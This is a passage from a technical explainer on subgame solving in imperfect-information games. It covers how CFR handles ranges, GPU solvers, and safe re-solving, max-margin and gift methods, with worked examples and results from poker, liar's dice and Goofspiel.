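This formula is enough when someone folds, because hand strength then doesn't matter. For a showdown, the program keeps the same running sums for each card during the sweep. The showdown calculation omits the formula's last term, because a hand is neither weaker nor stronger than itself.

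Other games offer different shortcuts. In Bluff, a version of liar's dice, the result depends only on how many dice match the last bid. Johanson, Bard and colleagues add up the opponent's reach for each possible number of matching dice, then compute one value for each number the player could have. With two dice each, the opponent's 21 possible rolls reduce to three groups. Kovařík, Milec and colleagues note that the winner is public at the end of a game of Battleship or Stratego, so the remaining hidden pieces no longer affect the payoff.

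### Speed in 2012 and in 2026

Johanson, Bard and colleagues introduced the vector walk into CFR when the usual method was chance sampling, which deals one hand to each player per iteration. Their public chance sampling draws only the public cards and updates every hand. It converged much faster than chance sampling in two shortened forms of hold'em, with 16 million and 94 million infosets. Two intermediate versions, which kept a vector for one player and dealt a single hand to the other, were slower than chance sampling. The full version is worthwhile because the sorted evaluation handles both vectors with about as much computation as one.

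The advantage depended on the size of the game. Poker programs of that period often grouped similar hands into buckets and solved the resulting smaller game. In the coarsest version tested, with 3.6 million infosets, chance sampling was faster. Many of the hands that public chance sampling updated together fell into the same bucket, so much of the work was wasted. Johanson, Bard and colleagues found that as the groupings became finer, public chance sampling matched chance sampling and then became faster. It was also faster in Bluff, which has no public dice, so each of its iterations there was a full iteration of CFR.

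Graphics processors have since made large trees much faster to solve. Kim (2024), in *GPU-Accelerated Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, rewrote CFR as matrix operations. This implementation ran up to 203.6 times as fast as the C++ version in OpenSpiel, a standard research library. Li and Huang (2026), in *GPU-CFR*, fixed the order of every operation in advance, so that the processor can replay a whole iteration with one command. On one Nvidia A100, their program took 0.397 milliseconds per CFR+ iteration on a hold'em subgame with 83,040 infosets and one public card to come. Across eight games, it was 30 to 80 times as fast as the best earlier GPU solver, from *Parallelizing Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2026).

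Most of that gain came from the data layout. On eight CPU threads, without a GPU, the program was 2 to 51 times as fast as the earlier solver running on an A100 GPU.

GPU-CFR stores individual histories instead of vectors of hands, at about 570 bytes each, so the subgame with 61 million histories would take about 35 GB, against 526 MB for the vector form with sorted hands. For larger trees, the other solver by Li and Huang uses hand vectors, prunes weak actions first and estimates values at the depth limit with a neural network. It took 47 to 54 milliseconds per iteration on a tree with over a billion histories, using five processor threads and the GPU of a desktop machine. In *Entropy regularized subgame solving sequential Bayesian games with public actions*, Mohammadpour, Sokota and colleagues report a GPU subgame solving method for public-action games in general that was one to two orders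 of magnitude faster than their baselines in liar's dice and hold'em.

In a fast solver laid out like GPU-CFR, ranges belong with the players' reach probabilities. Chance probabilities never change, so GPU-CFR multiplies them into the payoffs once, before the first iteration. It keeps the players' reach probabilities in two separate channels, both of which start at 1 at the root. To start from ranges, a programmer has to write them into those channels at the subgame's root histories. Multiplying them into the payoffs along with the chance factors would recreate the Bayesian subgame.

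### Normalised ranges

If the solver uses player 2's normalised range, every one of player 1's counterfactual values comes out divided by the original sum. In the small game, with a normalised range of one third and two thirds, the value of L falls from 0.25 to

1 × 1/3 − 0.25 × 2/3 = 1/6

Multiplying by the original sum of 1.5 restores 0.25. The mistake is harmless within the subgame, because a constant factor doesn't change the strategy that regret matching produces, but it matters once the value is used in the trunk. Suppose player 2 continues only 5% of the time with X and 10% with Y. The normalised range is still one third and two thirds, so the solver still returns 1/6, which is more than the 0.1 for exiting. But the true value is 0.025, because player 2 nearly always stops, so player 1 should exit.

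The probability of the public cards is a similar constant. A solver for one subgame can drop it, but a trunk solver that sums values over several possible next cards must include it.

The two players' values provide a useful check. For any pair of strategies, weighting each value by the owner's range and adding everything up must give zero:

Σᵢ r₁(i) v₁(i) + Σⱼ r₂(j) v₂(j) = 0

If player 1 plays L with both cards and enters with B a quarter of the time, player 1's part is 1 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.3125 and player 2's part is 0.5 × (−1.25) + 1 × 0.3125 = −0.3125, so the two sum to zero. A program that normalises a range when it computes the values but not when it weights them fails this check. A program that uses the normalised range in both places passes, but it still has to store the original sums.

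### Why the marginals are not enough

Sometimes a solver receives a joint distribution over pairs of hands, or each player's marginal distribution, which is the overall probability of each of that player's hands. In the small game, multiplying the two marginals gives the joint distribution because all four deals are equally likely, but this doesn't work if the players draw from the same deck.

Take a deck of three cards, J, Q and K, with one card for each player. Player 1 always reaches the public state, so player 1's range is 1 for every card. Player 2 reaches it never with J, half the time with Q and always with K. Four deals are possible:

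| Player 1, player 2 | True probability | Product of marginals, impossible deals removed |
|---|---|---|
| J, Q | 0.167 | 0.214 |
| J, K | 0.333 | 0.429 |
| Q, K | 0.333 | 0.286 |
| K, Q | 0.167 | 0.071 |

Player 1's marginals are one half for J, one third for Q and one sixth for K, although player 1 plays all three cards the same way. Player 1 rarely holds K only because player 2 usually has it. Multiplying the marginals and then removing the impossible deals counts this effect twice.

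The general relation is

marginal₁(i) = r₁(i) × C₁(i) / Z

where C₁(i) is the counterfactual reach of card i and Z is the total reach of the public state. To recover r₁ the solver has to divide by C₁(i), which itself depends on player 2's range, so it must find the two ranges together. Where the marginal is zero, division cannot show whether player 1 never plays the card or player 2's range rules it out. It is much easier to store each player's plain range from the start, as a running product of that player's own action probabilities.

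The stored ranges should cover the entire public state. Kovařík and colleagues prove that for any two histories in a public state, there are games where setting the reach of one to zero changes the value of the other.

### Converting outputs to counterfactual values

Solvers and neural networks return values on different scales. With the original entry probabilities of 1 and 0.25, the conversions for L in the small game are:

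| Output | Value returned | Multiply by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infoset value, A or B | 0.667 | Counterfactual reach, 0.375 | 0.25 |
| Value from player 2's normalised range, A or B | 0.167 | Sum of player 2's range, 1.5 | 0.25 |
| Value from the Bayesian subgame, A | 0.533 | Z / own reach, 0.46875 | 0.25 |
| Value from the Bayesian subgame, B | 0.133 | Z / own reach, 1.875 | 0.25 |

Li and Huang's real-time solver uses the conversion in the first row. Its network receives normalised ranges, and the solver multiplies the network's predictions by the reach of the opponent and chance before passing them up the tree.

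Some programs need a value for every history, but the network returns only one per infoset. Kovařík and colleagues suggest assigning the whole value to one history with positive counterfactual reach and zero to the rest. With A, player 1 faces X a third of the time, so the program can give the history A,X a value of 2 and A,Y a value of 0. The average is 2/3, the same as with the true history values of 4 and −1. The assigned values give correct results only for player 1, so player 2 needs a separate set.

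### Repairing the Bayesian subgame afterwards

The alternative from Burch's thesis starts with the Bayesian subgame and corrects its solution with a best response. Kovařík and colleagues set out the steps, which are as follows for player 1:

- Solve the Bayesian subgame with any algorithm that finds an equilibrium.
- Find the root infosets where player 1's own reach is zero but the counterfactual reach is positive.
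- Below each of these, work backwards from the end of the game. At every infoset that player 2 and chance allow, pick the action with the highest value against player 2's strategy, given the later choices already made.
- Replace player 1's strategy there with these choices, which together form a counterfactual best response.

If player 1 never enters with B, solving the Bayesian subgame may leave L and R with probability one half each. The backward pass gives L a counterfactual value of 0.25 and R a value of 0, so it picks L and returns 0.25.

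The correction does not affect player 2, because player 2's values give no weight to B. So if player 2 also has a card that never reaches the subgame, the solver can correct each player's strategy independently. Kovařík and colleagues prove that the result is counterfactually optimal.

This method suits a solver that accepts only ordinary games, such as a linear program, and it needs only one extra pass. It is weakest for a hand with a small but positive own reach, such as B when player 1 enters with it one time in a thousand. The rule does not adjust B, and converting B's value multiplies any error in the Bayesian subgame by Z / P₁(B), or about 375.

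The programmer could extend the correction to such rare hands with little harm, since they barely affect player 2's values. Extending it to common hands would be a mistake, because a best response usually puts all its probability on one action, and an opponent who meets it often could exploit that.

CFR with separate ranges avoids the division and trains every hand at full weight. For a hand with zero own reach, however, the regret bound ensures only that player 1's mean value over the run is not much below what a best response would earn against player 2's average strategy. It doesn't ensure that player 1's average strategy earns this much. Player 2's own learning provides that guarantee for hands that player 1 does play, but it gives no weight to hands with zero reach.

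For example, suppose player 1 has three actions with B. The first earns 1 if player 2 goes left, the second earns 1 if player 2 goes right, and the third always earns 0.6. Because of what player 1 does with other cards, player 2 goes left for the first half of a long run and right for the second half. Under regret matching, player 1 then chooses the first action for about five sixths of the run and the third for the rest. Against player 2's average strategy, which goes each way half the time, this mixture earns 5/6 × 0.5 + 1/6 × 0.6, or about 0.52, while the third action alone would earn 0.6.

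A best-response pass at the end fixes this too, so the two methods work well together. CFR with separate ranges finds a strategy for the hands that a player uses, however rarely, and one backward pass then finds one for the rest.

### When the game's representation hides public states

Both methods assume that the program can list the private information each player might have at a public state. In hold'em this is easy, because players get their only private cards at the start and every later move is public. The list is always a subset of the same 1,326 hands.

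A traditional game tree does not mark public information. To obtain a range from it, a program has to find every history connected to the current one by a chain of infosets, then group those histories by each player's private information. In the hold'em subgame above, it would go through more than a million histories at a single public state to produce two lists of 1,081 entries.

Kovařík, Milec and colleagues use a representation that labels each observation as public or private, which lets the program group infosets directly. The program must still determine which private states fit each public state and which actions are legal in each. In blind chess and dark chess, it is hard to work out what the opponent could have seen and done so far.

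They also show that any game can be rewritten so that, as in poker, every move is public. Suppose player 1 secretly chooses heads or tails. In the rewritten game, player 1 first receives one of two secret code books, then announces the choice in code, so the only hidden information is the code book. This makes the public states easy to find but makes the range at each one very large, because each further secret two-way choice needs another code book. Twenty such choices produce 2²⁰, or about a million, possible combinations.

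The fast results above come from poker, liar's dice and similar games, where much of the information is public. One iteration of the vector form takes at least as many steps as there are infosets, and in games with little public information it may take almost as many as there are histories. Kovařík, Milec and colleagues expect both forms of CFR to be too slow for hidden-information versions of chess unless programmers find other structure to exploit.

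## When the opponent's range is unknown

Solvers often take player 2's range from the blueprint, the strategy computed in advance for the whole game. But player 2 may have played differently, and player 1 cannot observe this during a game.

Burch and colleagues use rock-paper-scissors to show the danger. The opponent chooses in secret, and the player using a solver then answers. The opponent's choice is the trunk and the answer is the subgame. In equilibrium the opponent picks each option a third of the time, so the range is uniform. Every answer to a uniform range earns 0 on average, so the solver may return "always rock" as an optimal strategy. The player then loses 1 every game to an opponent who switches to paper.

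This example uses the true equilibrium range. An opponent in equilibrium mixes so that several answers earn the same, so solving against that fixed range does not determine the right proportions in which to mix them. A slight error in the range can be just as harmful. Kubicek and colleagues use a form of matching pennies in which matching on tails pays double. The equilibrium range puts two thirds on heads. The solver always answers heads if the assumed probability of heads is slightly higher than that, and always tails if it is slightly lower.

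The small game has the same weakness. Keep player 1's entry probabilities of 1 with A and 0.25 with B, and let ℓ be the probability of L at the last choice with either card. Player 2's best response is to stop with X and continue with Y. Player 1 then earns 0.2 × 0.375 = 0.075 from exiting and loses 0.3125ℓ after entering. The value of the game is 0.2, so player 1's exploitability is

0.2 − (0.075 − 0.3125ℓ) = 0.125 + 0.3125ℓ

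If the blueprint plays L half the time, its exploitability is 0.281. A solver that assumes player 2's usual range of 0.5 for X and 1 for Y finds that L is better and always plays it, which raises exploitability to 0.438.

### The re-solving game

Burch and colleagues' remedy is to let the opponent choose whether to enter the subgame, so that the solver no longer needs the opponent's range. In what follows, player 1's strategy is being re-solved and player 2 is the opponent. For each of player 2's infosets J at the root of the subgame, let w(J) be player 2's counterfactual value when player 2 plays a best response to the blueprint from there on. Let C₂(J) be player 2's counterfactual reach of J, which contains the factors of player 1 and chance. The re-solving game then works as follows:

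- Chance draws a root history g with probability P₁(g) × P_c(g) / k, where k is the sum of P₁ × P_c over all root histories.
- Player 2, who knows only the infoset J, either enters the subgame or takes a fixed payoff of k × w(J) / C₂(J).
- If player 2 enters, play continues under the original rules, with every payoff multiplied by k.

The draw leaves out player 2's reach factor because player 2's decision whether to enter replaces it. Multiplying the payoffs by k cancels the division by k in the draw. Chance picks J with probability C₂(J) / k, so taking the fixed payoff at J adds exactly w(J) to player 2's total, and entering adds player 2's ordinary counterfactual value.

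The draw includes player 1's own reach, as in the Bayesian subgame. This is harmless as long as player 1's range is fixed and the solver keeps only the strategy, because player 1 will never hold a card for which their own reach is zero.

In the small game k is 0.625. The draw picks A,X and A,Y with probability 0.4 each, and B,X and B,Y with probability 0.1 each. With a blueprint that plays L half the time, player 2's options are:

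| Player 2's card | Probability of the draw | Fixed payoff | Contribution if player 2 takes it | Contribution if player 2 enters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.5 | −1.25 | −0.625 | −1.25ℓ |
| Y | 0.5 | 0.3125 | 0.15625 | 0.3125ℓ |

If player 1 raises ℓ above one half, player 2 takes the fixed payoff with X and enters with Y, and earns more than before. If player 1 lowers ℓ below one half, player 2 enters with X and takes the fixed payoff with Y, and again earns more. Player 1's best choice is therefore ℓ = 0.5, so the re-solving game rules out the harmful change to "always L", although in this case it also yields no improvement.

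### Why exploitability cannot rise

Let b(J) be the same quantity as w(J), but against player 1's new strategy in the subgame. A best response by player 2 in the re-solving game takes the better option at each root infoset, so it earns

Σ_J max(w(J), b(J))

This total is never below the sum of the w(J). Player 1 can hold player 2 to exactly that sum by playing the blueprint, because then b(J) = w(J) everywhere. Any equilibrium strategy for player 1 must do equally well, which is possible only if b(J) is at most w(J) at every root infoset.

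This inequality also holds further up the trunk. By the addition rule, player 2's counterfactual value for an action is the sum of the values of whatever may follow. Player 1's trunk strategy is the same as before, so player 2's best-response values outside the subgame have not changed, while those at its root have fallen or stayed the same. So no action's sum has increased, and neither has the largest sum at any of player 2's decisions. Repeating this step up to the start of the game shows that a best response to the new strategy earns no more than a best response to the blueprint did.

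The proof makes no assumption about how often player 2 reaches the subgame or with which cards. It also uses very little of the blueprint, so a program can discard its strategy for the subgame and keep only player 1's range and one number per opposing infoset. This was one of the uses Burch and colleagues originally had in mind. They estimate that their decomposition algorithm, CFR-D, could solve limit hold'em in less than 16 GB of memory, whereas the complete strategy would take more than 200 TB.

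In practice the stored values and the solution are both approximate. If player 2 has N root infosets, each stored value is within ε_S of the true best-response value, and the new strategy is exploitable by ε_R in the re-solving game, then Burch and colleagues prove that exploitability rises by at most

(N − 1)ε_S + ε_R

Moravčík and colleagues tightened this bound in the DeepStack proofs. If the errors in all the stored values add up to ε_E, the rise is at most ε_E + ε_R.

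Overestimating a value allows player 1 to give away more than the blueprint did, while underestimating it sets a target that no strategy can meet. Player 1 may then sacrifice something elsewhere in trying to meet it. If w for X in the small game were −0.7 instead of −0.625, player 1 would raise ℓ to 0.56 to push player 2's value with X down to −0.7, and player 2 would gain with Y. Exploitability would rise by 0.019, well within the limit of 0.075.

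### The entry decision as a range

CFR handles the entry decision like any other. Each of player 2's root infosets has a learner with two actions, and regret matching gives the probability of entering. These probabilities form a vector over player 2's private information, which player 1's walk through the subgame uses as player 2's range. Player 2's walk uses player 1's known range and returns a counterfactual value for entering at each J. The program compares this value with w(J) and updates the two regrets, which gives a new range for the next iteration.

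Suppose player 1 currently always plays L in the small game. Entering with X is worth −1.25 to player 2, compared with −0.625 for the fixed payoff, so the regret for entering with X falls. Entering with Y is worth 0.3125, compared with 0.15625, so that regret rises. If these updates outweigh the regrets accumulated earlier, the next range is 0 for X and 1 for Y. L then has a counterfactual value of −0.25 for player 1, who shifts towards R. If player 1 shifts too far, player 2 starts to enter with X instead.

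In the long run, player 2 must enter with Y four times as often as with X, because L and R earn the same only at that ratio, and player 1 then has no reason to move away from ℓ = 0.5. In the blueprint's range, the ratio is two to one. The solver therefore builds the range that makes player 1's safe strategy a best response, not an estimate of how the opponent has played.

This range changes between iterations, but player 1's regrets remain consistent. Entering is a real decision in the re-solving game, so player 1's counterfactual reach includes its probability, as it does for any other move by player 2.

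### Starting from an estimated range

Learning which hands the opponent should enter the subgame with can take many iterations. Moravčík and colleagues therefore gave DeepStack two ways to use an estimate of the opponent's range, both with a weight b of 0.9.

The conservative way changes only the deal. The re-solving game draws the opponent's hand from a mixture of 90% estimated range and 10% uniform range, rather than uniformly at random. The opponent can still take the fixed payoff with every hand. The guarantee holds for any deal that gives every hand a positive probability, including this one. The deal changes how much each hand contributes to the total, but player 1 still cannot reach the minimum if any opponent's hand earns more than its fixed payoff.

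The aggressive method deals the opponent a hand from the estimated range with probability 0.9 and forces them to enter with it. Otherwise, the opponent receives a uniformly random hand and may choose whether to enter. This is even faster if the estimate is good, but the guarantee no longer holds if it is wrong.

In the small game, player 2's normalised range is one third for X and two thirds for Y. The conservative deal gives X a probability of 0.35 and Y 0.65, and player 1's best choice is still ℓ = 0.5. With the aggressive deal, each increase in ℓ gains player 1 more against the hands that player 2 must enter with than it loses against the others, so player 1 always plays L. Exploitability rises to 0.438, as it did with a fixed range. Player 1 switches to always playing L whenever b is above 3/7 (about 0.43), and ℓ stays at 0.5 below that.

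DeepStack uses an estimate of the opponent's range only for its first action in a betting round, when its search tree is largest. The estimate comes from its last solve in the previous round. If DeepStack acts second, the opponent has already made a move that changes their range, so it uses the conservative method. If it acts first, the opponent can only have checked or called since the last solve. That solve already produced an estimate of their range after either move, so DeepStack uses the aggressive method.

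### Max-margin and reach subgame solving

A safe strategy can still be a bad one, because the re-solving game requires only that no opposing infoset become more valuable, and the blueprint always meets that requirement. Moravcik, Schmid and colleagues (2016), in *Refining Subgames in Large Imperfect Information Games*, point out that re-solving may therefore return the blueprint even when much stronger strategies exist. They propose maximising the margin instead.

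The margin of an opposing infoset is the amount by which the new strategy lowers its best-response value. Max-margin solving, as Brown and Sandholm define it, uses infoset values and looks for the strategy that maximises the smallest margin over all root infosets. To find it with CFR, a program subtracts the old best-response value of each root infoset J from every payoff that follows J and removes the opponent's option of a fixed payoff. The opponent chooses which root infoset to start from, and chance then draws a history within it in proportion to counterfactual reach. Since the opponent picks the infoset with the smallest margin, player 1 has to raise that margin.

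Reach subgame solving, which Brown and Sandholm introduced, also accounts for mistakes the opponent must have made to reach the subgame. If a different earlier action would have earned the opponent more, the difference is called a gift. Player 1 can let the opponent's value at the infoset rise by up to that amount, because the opponent would still do no better by going there. The method adds the gifts along the path to the fixed payoff, or to the margin, which leaves player 1 free to defend against other hands.

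The Coin Toss game, where player 1 sells the coin for 0.50 after heads or −0.50 after tails, or plays on and lets player 2 guess, shows the differences. Player 2 is now the one re-solving and can also forfeit, which pays player 1 a dollar. In the blueprint, player 1 plays on with probability 0.75 after heads and 0.5 after tails, and player 2 guesses heads half the time, guesses tails a quarter of the time and otherwise forfeits. The value of the game is zero, so player 2's exploitability is whatever player 1's best response earns:

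| Method | Player 2 guesses heads | Exploitability, dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | 0.5, and forfeits 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Fixed range from the blueprint | 1 | 0.75 |
| Re-solving, without forfeits | Anything from 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.25 to 0.50 |
| Max-margin | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| Max-margin with gifts | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Optimal | 0.25 | 0 |

The fixed range makes heads 60% likely, so player 2 always guesses heads. Player 1 responds by selling after heads and playing on after tails. The gift in this game comes from heads, where playing on against the blueprint earns player 1 nothing and selling earns 0.50. Player 2 can therefore let the value of playing on after heads rise by 0.50.

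Gifts also explain why re-solving could not improve the small game's blueprint. With X, player 2 has an infoset value of −2 for continuing and 0 for stopping, so the gift is 2. Once the method adds this gift to the margin for X, the margins are 4ℓ for X and 0.5 − ℓ for Y. The smaller margin is largest at ℓ = 0.1, where both are 0.4, and exploitability drops from 0.281 to 0.156. Without the gift, max-margin solving would return ℓ = 0.5, as re-solving does.

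A program that re-solves any subgame it reaches has in effect changed its strategy in all of them, so it must not use the same gift twice. Suppose a public chance event splits the Coin Toss subgame into two equally likely copies. Player 2 could let the value after heads rise by 1 in one copy, or by 0.50 in each, but not by 1 in both. The gift may also shrink if re-solving elsewhere lowers the value of the action the opponent declined. Brown and Sandholm therefore count only alternatives that end the game immediately. In *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*, Zhang and Sandholm (2025) instead estimate the gift from the current strategies and add it to the fixed payoffs of either the re-solving or the max-margin game.

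### Equilibria that play badly where the opponent does not enter

Both kinds of game usually have many equilibria. All are safe and have the same value in the game being solved, but Kubíček and colleagues show that their exploitability in the full game can differ greatly.

The same cause makes the Bayesian subgame unreliable at infosets with zero reach. If the opponent always takes the fixed payoff with certain hands, some of player 1's infosets may never be reached in the re-solving game, and an equilibrium strategy can play anything there. In one of Kubíček and colleagues' examples, a strategy with an exploitability of 4/9 and another with zero exploitability are both equilibria of the same re-solving game, and of the max-margin game.

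A simpler example is a form of matching pennies with an option to forfeit. Player 2 secretly picks heads or tails. Player 1 then earns 1 for matching, 0 for not matching and −1 for forfeiting. Under the blueprint, player 1 forfeits half the time and otherwise answers heads. Forfeiting is always a mistake, but player 1 can keep this strategy in the re-solving game because player 2 can take the fixed payoffs and never enter the subgame.

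Kubíček and colleagues fix this by making the opponent enter with at least a small probability at every added decision. Each action there must have probability at least ε times a chosen prior, and the solution is the limit as ε goes to zero. They call this a gadget game sequential equilibrium. In matching pennies, player 1 can no longer forfeit without consequence, because player 2 now sometimes enters.

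The result is still an equilibrium of the re-solving game, so the safety proof applies. Restricting the search this way also loses nothing, because for every equilibrium there is a refined one, possibly with a different prior, that is at least as good for player 1 at each of the opponent's root infosets.

The prior is an assumed range for player 1 to prepare for, but it only affects the choice among strategies that are already safe. Kubíček and colleagues make it proportional to the opponent's reach in the blueprint, with a minimum of 0.001. DeepStack's aggressive method also forces the opponent to enter the subgame, but does so 90% of the time, which is enough to override the safety conditions.

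Solvers need few changes to compute the refined equilibria. In CFR, the solver mixes a share ε of the prior into the opponent's entry strategy and transforms the regrets to match. In a linear program, the prior enters the objective with weight ε. The chosen ε is small enough if the solution remains optimal when ε is set to zero.

The matching pennies example also casts doubt on the common view that max-margin solving is better than re-solving. The max-margin game's only equilibrium there plays heads with probability 0.75 and tails with probability 0.25, a strategy with an exploitability of 0.25. The full game's equilibrium, half heads and half tails, is a solution of the re-solving game but not of the max-margin game. The max-margin opponent picks the infoset where player 1 has improved least on the blueprint, so the blueprint's mistakes bias the solution. Moravčík and colleagues had already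 found in early tests that re-solving worked better than max-margin for DeepStack. Obscuro, Zhang and Sandholm's program for dark chess, solves both games and uses a heuristic to choose between the solutions.

Neither game can correct every bad blueprint. If player 1's blueprint for rock-paper-scissors is always rock, scissors is worth −1 to the opponent. Any other strategy for player 1 would raise that value, so solving either game returns "always rock", which is safe in the sense of the theorem but always loses to paper.

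### How safe and unsafe solving compare

Burch and colleagues compared their re-solving game with unsafe solving, which fixes both ranges at the blueprint's. They tested both methods in Leduc hold'em, which has a six-card deck and 936 infosets. They started with an almost exact equilibrium, discarded the strategies in all five subgames after the first betting round, and re-solved those subgames. With the re-solving game, exploitability kept falling towards zero in proportion to 1/√T, as CFR's bound predicts. With unsafe solving, it levelled off at about 0.080 chips per hand. The re-solving game took only about 0.1% longer.

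Burch and colleagues then tried to improve a weak strategy from a simplified game in which, for example, a player holding a jack could not tell a queen on the table from a king. The strategy's exploitability was 0.382 chips per hand. Re-solving reduced this to 0.33 within 200 iterations and to between 0.23 and 0.29 after 2,000. With the unsafe method, it was still 0.39 after 6,250 iterations. But when they played the new strategies against the original one, where the unsafe method's assumption about the opponent's earlier play was exactly right, that method won about 0.004 chips per hand more than re-solving.

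Brown and Sandholm measured exploitability in much larger games, in thousandths of a big blind per hand. They used shortened forms of no-limit hold'em that end after the flop (the first three public cards) or the turn (the fourth). Each blueprint grouped the hands of the last round into buckets, and the subgame solver then used every hand separately. Four of the nine settings were:

| Method | Small flop game, 30,000 buckets | Large flop game, 200 buckets | Large flop game, 30,000 buckets | Turn game, 20,000 buckets |
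|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | 9.1 | 283.7 | 41.4 | 345.5 |
| Unsafe | 0.6 | 65.6 | 396.8 | 79.3 |
| Re-solving | 5.4 | 179.6 | 23.1 | 251.8 |
| Max-margin | 4.3 | 134.7 | 19.5 | 234.4 |
| Max-margin with gifts | 4.1 | 134.0 | 18.8 | 233.5 |
| Estimated payoffs with gifts | 2.3 | 49.3 | 9.8 | 72.6 |

The unsafe method had lower exploitability than re-solving and max-margin in eight of the nine settings, often by a factor of two or more. In the ninth, it was almost ten times as exploitable as the blueprint it was meant to improve. It is usually impossible to know in advance which result the method will give, because measuring exploitability requires computing a best response in the full game.

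Gifts helped only slightly here because the theorem requires the program to divide each gift among all 1,755 possible flops. Brown and Sandholm also tried multiplying the gifts by 1,755. This weakens the guarantee, but it lowered exploitability further in all nine settings. In a separate test, however, multiplying by 100,000 gave a worse result than using no gifts.

The method in the last row of the table replaces the fixed payoffs with estimates of what the opponent would earn if both players played well. A poor strategy can still give a good estimate. In one flop game, a simplified version 0.02% of the size produced strategies that lost 112 and 21 to a best response, but its estimate of player 2's equilibrium winnings was 35, close to the true figure of about 37. The method also treats the estimates as uncertain, so player 1 will accept a tiny loss at one infoset in return for a large gain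 at another. It was less exploitable than the unsafe method in six of the nine settings. It no longer guarantees a strategy as good as the blueprint, but for max-margin solving with estimates, Brown and Sandholm prove that exploitability is at most twice the largest estimation error above the lowest level achievable by changing play only in the subgames.

An opponent can also make a bet that the blueprint does not include and so gives no probability for, which leaves no range after the bet. The safe methods can start just after the bet, using estimated payoffs, but the unsafe method must go back one decision and solve a larger subgame. Brown and Sandholm tested this in a flop game by leaving bets of three quarters of the pot out of the blueprint. The unsafe method had an exploitability of 148.3, re-solving 150.2, max-margin 122.0 and max-margin with gifts 119.1. The standard alternative,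 which treats the bet as the nearest one in the blueprint, had an exploitability of 1,465.

Kubíček and colleagues studied how the results depend on the quality of the blueprint in Leduc hold'em, liar's dice and five-card Goofspiel, a bidding game. For each game they took 25 blueprints from different stages of a CFR run and generated another 20 at random. They then re-solved subgames for 5,000 iterations with ε set to 0.001.

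Unsafe solving did well with poor blueprints and got worse as the blueprints improved. This is consistent with the 2014 results, where it did the most harm relative to an almost exact blueprint. When the blueprint is poor, any sensible response can improve on it considerably, while the safe methods are constrained by its best-response values, which are weak targets. Near equilibrium, there is little left to gain, and a fixed range no longer keeps player 1 to the right mixture.

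The forced entry probability removed much of the safe methods' disadvantage. It often lowered exploitability, in some cases by more than half, and never raised it. The re-solving game with a blueprint prior did about as well as unsafe solving on poor blueprints and kept its guarantee on good ones. It also beat max-margin in Leduc hold'em. Convergence took more iterations with the prior, but stopping early gave results no worse than without it.

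Kubíček and colleagues also played the methods against each other in larger versions of Goofspiel and liar's dice, where a learned value function replaced the later part of the game. In Goofspiel, unsafe solving did well and max-margin did badly, while in liar's dice the results were reversed. Re-solving with a blueprint prior was competitive against all opponents in both games.

Kubicek and colleagues trained neural networks with a policy-gradient method instead of CFR, and used a small temporary network for the opponent's entry decision. In small games with weak blueprints, re-solving reduced exploitability more than the unsafe method did. With the strongest blueprints in Goofspiel and Leduc hold'em, re-solving raised exploitability slightly. The safety proof applies only to a solver that has converged, and theirs had limited time and noisy estimates of the fixed payoffs. In large games,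 where they could measure only results against the blueprint, the unsafe method often won by a larger margin. This may be because their version of re-solving scales each update by the probability of entering, which slows learning.

Their unsafe method had some protection, because a penalty of strength η kept the new strategy close to the blueprint. They prove that if the blueprint's exploitability is ε and the program solves the whole game this way, exploitability rises by at most an amount proportional to √(ε/η). The increase is therefore small when the blueprint is strong. The bound does not apply to solving a single subgame with an assumed range, which can raise exploitability in the full game by more.

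### Three or more players

The safety proof requires two players with opposite interests. With more players, even the root draw is a problem. Player 2's counterfactual reach should include player 3's earlier moves, and vice versa, but a single draw based only on the re-solving player and chance omits both factors. Li and Huang (2026) prove in *Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games* that this gives the opponents the wrong beliefs. As a result, the standard re-solving game can show a gain for an opponent even when the strategy has not changed.

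Correct weights would not be enough, because value can also move between opponents. In one of Li and Huang's examples, player 1's new action takes a point from player 2 and gives it to player 3, without lowering player 1's payoff. Player 2 can then gain a point by changing action, so the strategies are no longer an equilibrium. But player 2's margin is zero, because changing action would only restore their earlier payoff. Player 3, who gained the point, has the negative margin.

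Li and Huang measure safety by the most that any single player can gain by deviating, and they prove an upper bound on how much re-solving can increase that gain. When payoffs always add up to the same total, the bound has three parts: what the re-solving player could already have gained in the subgame, the solver's error, and the opponents' best-response gains over their old values. A program can compute the bound after each solve and keep the blueprint if the bound is too high.

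In three-player versions of two small games, re-solving without the check raised the largest gain beyond a small tolerance in 80% of updates in Kuhn poker and 12% in Leduc poker. Using the standard re-solving game reduced these rates to 29% and 2%. With the check, the program accepted no harmful updates but also rejected many harmless ones. It accepted 41% of the standard re-solving updates in Kuhn poker and 86% in Leduc. With six players, the solve took 170 minutes and the check took another 27 seconds.

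## Ranges that change during a solve and between moves

When a solver works on the trunk, both players' strategies there change in every iteration, and so do the ranges at the root of each subgame. When a program plays a complete game, the ranges also change between moves, because each action or new card changes the situation from which it must solve next.

### Solving every subgame again in each iteration

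CFR-D, the decomposition algorithm of Burch and colleagues, solves every subgame again whenever the ranges change. One iteration works as follows:

- Compute both players' ranges at the root of each subgame from the current trunk strategies.
- Solve the subgames one at a time for those ranges. Keep each player's counterfactual values at the root and discard the strategies.
- Add the root values to running averages, pass them up the trunk and update the regrets there.

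In the small game, suppose every choice in the trunk starts with probability 0.5. The first two iterations are:

| Iteration | Player 1 enters with A, B | Player 2 continues with X, Y | Subgame solution | Player 1's values, A and B | Player 2's values, X and Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | L | 0.375, 0.375 | −1, 0.25 |
| 2 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | R | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

After the first iteration, player 2 stops with X, because it lost 1 by continuing. Player 1 then faces only Y, so the solution changes from L to R and the value of entering falls from 0.375 to 0. Exiting is worth 0.1, so the regret for exiting starts to rise, and by the fourth iteration player 1 enters only 69% of the time.

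The average root values remain useful after the strategies are gone. For player 2 they are −0.5 with X and 0.125 with Y, which equal the values of continuing against player 1's average strategy. That strategy enters 75% of the time and then plays L with probability 1/3. The 1/3 comes from weighting by player 1's own reach, 0.5 for L and 1 for R. Continuing with X against this strategy loses 0.25 × (0.75 + 0.75) × 4/3 = 0.5. The plain average works because player 2's counterfactual values already include player 1's reach as a factor. It doesn't work for player 2's infoset values with X, which are −4 and 0. Their plain average is −2, but the correct value is −4/3.

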